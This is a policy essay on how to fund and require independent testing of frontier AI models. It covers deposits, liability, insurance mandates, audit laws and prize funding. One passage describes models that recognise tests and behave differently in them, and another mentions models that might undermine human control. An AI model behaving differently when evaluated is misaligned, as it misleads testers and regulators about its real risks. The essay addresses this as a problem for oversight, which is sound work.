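Testers with limited access are likely to find few problems. Outside testers often have no more access than customers do, and even chosen partners face limits, such as the short time allowed for testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and the restrictions on OpenAI's embedded evaluators in 2026.

A common fund could take a deposit from each developer and repay it only after the testers confirmed they had received the agreed access. The deposit would have to be large, because if delaying a release costs a developer $10 million a day, it would rather lose a $20 million deposit than wait more than two days. A cheaper measure is for testers to list in their reports everything they asked for and did not get, but this works only if governments and customers treat a test with restricted access as incomplete.

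#### Models that detect tests

Gujarat's auditors scheduled their visits in advance, so a factory could have switched on its pollution controls just for the day. A similar problem can arise in AI testing without anyone planning it, because models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

Testers can repeat a test after release, using an ordinary customer account and tasks that look like everyday work. A large difference from the first result would suggest that the model detected the test and changed its behavior, or that the developer sold a different version from the one it submitted. Realistic tasks take longer to write, and records of how the model behaves with real customers raise privacy problems. If a repeat cost $300,000, the full price of a campaign in the earlier example, repeating one campaign in five would add an average of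 $60,000 per campaign.

The fund could also hold back part of the tester's fee until the repeat check. If it held back 20% of the $300,000 for a year, the tester would receive $240,000 against costs of $250,000 and would have to cover the other $10,000 in the meantime. A large consultancy could do that easily, but a small non-profit with several campaigns under way might struggle. The fund should keep the money only if the repeat check finds something that the agreed method should have caught. Otherwise testers would lose pay for missing behaviour that no available test could have revealed.

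## Would liability, insurance or a legal duty to test do the job better?

Prizes, advance commitments and testing credits mostly spend public or charitable money on checking products that private companies sell for profit. A government could make the companies pay instead, by holding them liable for harm, requiring them to insure against it, or ordering them to have their models tested. A legal duty to test would probably raise the most money for tests that already exist. It would do much less for tests that nobody has invented yet, or for models whose makers the law cannot reach.

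### Why the developer should pay

A company that builds a dangerous product owes the public reasonable care, which includes finding out what the product can do. If a charity pays for the tests, the company keeps the profit without paying for that care. Frontier developers can afford such tests. The laboratory trial with novices cost less than 0.4% as much as a $500 million model.

Subsidies can also distort decisions about what to build. Suppose a developer expects a specialised biology model to earn $5 million in profit, and proper testing would cost $8 million. If the developer has to pay, it will probably drop the model. If a fund pays, the developer releases it, and donors have spent $8 million to produce $5 million in profit. That could still be worthwhile if scientists gain far more from the model than they pay for it, but a fund that subsidises every test would pay whether or not they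 do. Developers may also delay tests they would otherwise have bought, hoping a fund will pay for them next year.

This is a strong objection to spending taxpayers' or donors' money, but not to paying for results, because a compulsory levy on developers could finance a prize or an advance commitment. The proposed AI Assessment Fund would do something similar with developers' voluntary contributions.

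### What liability would pay for

A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for faults first, and records of thorough testing may help it in court. But its incentive is only as large as the damages it expects to pay. A testing programme saves the company, on average,

fall in the chance of an accident × damages it could pay × chance that victims win

In the earlier example of a $1 trillion accident, testing saved the company at most $50 million, compared with $500 million for society. If victims had only a 20% chance of winning, that maximum would fall to $10 million. Their chance may be even lower after an epidemic, because the person who started it might have used several chatbots and a textbook, and investigators might never recover the conversations.

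Limited assets matter less for smaller disasters. In December 2025 Trout asked which AI companies could survive a $20 billion bill, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft easily could, but several start-ups probably could not. But Anthropic, which Trout listed at about $60 billion, was valued at $900 billion by June 2026, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Trout was surprised to conclude that the race for customers, and companies' reluctance to pay for safety research that rivals can copy, distort incentives more than limited assets do.

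Liability also does little to encourage new kinds of test. To win a negligence case, victims have to show that the company was careless, and courts tend to compare its conduct with what the rest of the industry does. If no developer runs eight-week laboratory trials, a company does not look careless for skipping one, and running one may create evidence against it. Strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took care, would stop the industry from protecting itself by keeping its standards low. But victims would still have to trace the harm to a particular company, and that company would have to be able to pay.

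### Insurance with a mandate

An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to inspect its customer. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. Car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash. Trout thinks an AI insurer could similarly pay for research on tests for dangerous capabilities.

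Insurers are unlikely to cover AI catastrophes unprompted. Existing policies almost certainly exclude radiological harm, war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure. Trout expects, from conversations with insurers, that a few would cover an AI catastrophe up to a few hundred million dollars. The annual premium would be perhaps 6% to 10% of that limit, or $18 million to $30 million for $300 million of cover. Commercial insurers would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million.

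Trout therefore proposes an insurance mandate with strict conditions. It would apply only to the few most advanced developers and to named catastrophes, and would require at least about $2 billion of cover without the usual exclusions. Developers could not use their own insurance subsidiary, because it would have little reason to challenge its parent. The government would encourage them to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they failed to agree, the government would make insurers share the risk through a joint underwriting association, probably at higher premiums.

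The nuclear industry offers some support for this plan. Its mutual insurer accepts only members of an industry body that inspects plants, and the inspections affect premiums. But the companies set up both organisations after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which happened even though operators already had liability insurance. Federal regulators can also revoke a plant's licence, so insurance alone does not explain later improvements.

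Even with $2 billion of cover, an insurer would bear only a small share of the losses from the worst accidents. Halving a one-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion accident would save the insurer $1 million in expected claims (0.0005 × $2 billion), which wouldn't pay for even one trial like the one with novices. If the insurer put the chance of a full claim at 5%, halving it would save $50 million, enough for about 26 trials. The mandate would create much more demand for testing against dangers that insurers think fairly likely than against unlikely catastrophes.

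Insurers also have to know that a danger exists before they can price it. Trout finds that they price uncertain but recognised risks fairly well, but have suffered ruinous losses from dangers they had not considered, such as terrorism on the scale of the September 11 attacks. A publicly funded trial that measured a new danger could help insurers decide what to charge for covering it.

Trout still calls public grants essential for exploratory safety research, whose benefits spread well beyond whoever pays for it. A single insurer for the whole industry would capture more of those benefits than one developer could. But it would have little reason to fund entirely new ways of building AI unrelated to its customers' existing products.

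### What the law requires now

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are mainly transparency laws. Large developers have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors, but neither law requires them to hire one. Companies that sign the European code of practice, published in 2025, agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

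Illinois has gone further with SB 315, its law on yearly outside audits, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Edinger (2026) presents the audits as a new standard in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. According to Transformer, the auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework. A company whose framework does not promise a laboratory trial can therefore pass without one.

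### Proposals for stronger duties

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal led by AVERI's Miles Brundage, would have auditors use confidential information to examine the whole company as well as its models. It sets out four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and would apply to frontier AI generally. The second is the near-term goal for the leading companies, and would let auditors see more internal information and rely less on what the company told them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level, so the proposal calls for governments, philanthropists and developers to fund the research needed.

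The proposal would also set up a non-profit body to supervise auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation. Audit findings would lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer held, for example after a major change to a model. This would give auditors repeat business, which a one-off prize cannot do.

In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, CAISI would license "independent verification organizations", and frontier developers would have to hire one for regular audits. Unlike the Illinois auditors, these organisations would judge whether a company's precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate. The draft did not require companies to follow the auditors' recommendations, but an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would. The bill would also give CAISI $100 million a year.

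In return, the draft would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. House Democrats signalled they would oppose it, and some senior Republicans thought it left the states too much freedom. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would similarly impose a duty of care on AI companies while overriding state AI laws. A weak federal duty could therefore leave less demand for testing than the state laws it replaced.

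On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). One is mandatory testing by government agencies or by organisations they license. The tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security risks, and the government could block a model's release or further training (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Developers would also have to give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as an employee.

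A rule of this kind would bind even the least careful company, which a voluntary fund would not. It would also suit Anthropic, which already pays for outside evaluation and would no longer compete with rivals that don't. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates objected to an earlier bill Anthropic drafted, saying it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company agreed to revise it.

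Amodei wants the new rules to add to liability, not replace it, and would keep liability based on fault (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Fault-based liability fits poorly with the insurance mandate. Trout warns that where courts judge care by industry practice, a single insurer for the whole industry has less interest in research that would raise the standard of care.

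Congress may not pass any of this soon, but donors can act without it. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation, though another expert thought some Republicans might cooperate.

### What a duty would leave unpaid

A developer under a duty to test will usually buy the cheapest test that satisfies the regulator. Suppose a better test costs $5 million to invent and $250,000 to run, and developers between them have to buy ten runs a year. At a price of $300,000 a run, the inventor would need ten years to recover the $5 million, by which time the test would be long out of date. At $500,000 it would take two years, but developers would keep buying the old test for as long as the regulator accepted it. The regulator cannot sensibly require a test that does not exist yet, so the inventor has to gamble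 that the regulator will require it later. A prize or a grant removes much of that risk.

Many of the necessary tests do not exist. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal for federal rules and found that most of what the system would need, including ways to measure danger and institutions to carry out the assessments, "has yet to be built".

The gap is widest for loss of control. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims on the subject are too vague to verify. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks outsiders should focus on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. An audit duty would not pay for such open-ended work unless the law specifically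 required it. Grants suit this work better than pull funding, because it is hard to specify in advance what a successful investigation would find.

A legal duty to test also does not create more testers. If the law required ten laboratory trials a year and the available teams could run only four, releases would have to wait or the regulator would have to accept weaker tests. The European code avoids the delay by exempting companies that cannot find an evaluator, but their models then go without an outside test. Higher fees would attract more people over time, although training them could take years. Anthropic's framework for mandatory testing, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says governments and industry should make sure independent evaluators have funding and access to models.

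A legal duty to test would miss some developers. Anthropic's framework would cover a model only if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and its developer either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development, according to Quartz (2026). A small company that removed the safeguards from an open-weight model would probably not be covered. A foreign developer could ignore an American testing order and still publish its model's weights for Americans to download.

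### Combining a duty with pull funding

Once a good test exists and the law requires it, developers should pay for it. The hypothetical $60 million fund would spend $12 million a year on 40 test campaigns. If a law made five developers split the cost of those campaigns equally, each would pay $2.4 million a year, and any public money spent on the campaigns would only save the developers money. The fund's contract could say that once such a law takes effect, the remaining money goes to testing open-weight models whose makers the law does not cover. Testers would keep their guaranteed sales, and the fund would stop paying for tests that developers had to buy.

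Until then, the fund could keep teams together and help legislators learn which tests work well enough to require. A duty with a fixed starting date would work a little like an advance commitment, since testers could hire staff expecting customers. But it would be less reliable than a contract, because a legislature could delay or repeal it.

Pull funding for closed models would work better if the law guaranteed testers access. In the earlier example, an attempt costs $2 million and has a 25% chance of success, so the reward needed is $8 million. A one-in-four chance that the developer would withdraw access partway through would raise that to about $10.7 million. A law that required only access would save the funder the extra $2.7 million, and the developer would have to provide little more than staff time and computing.
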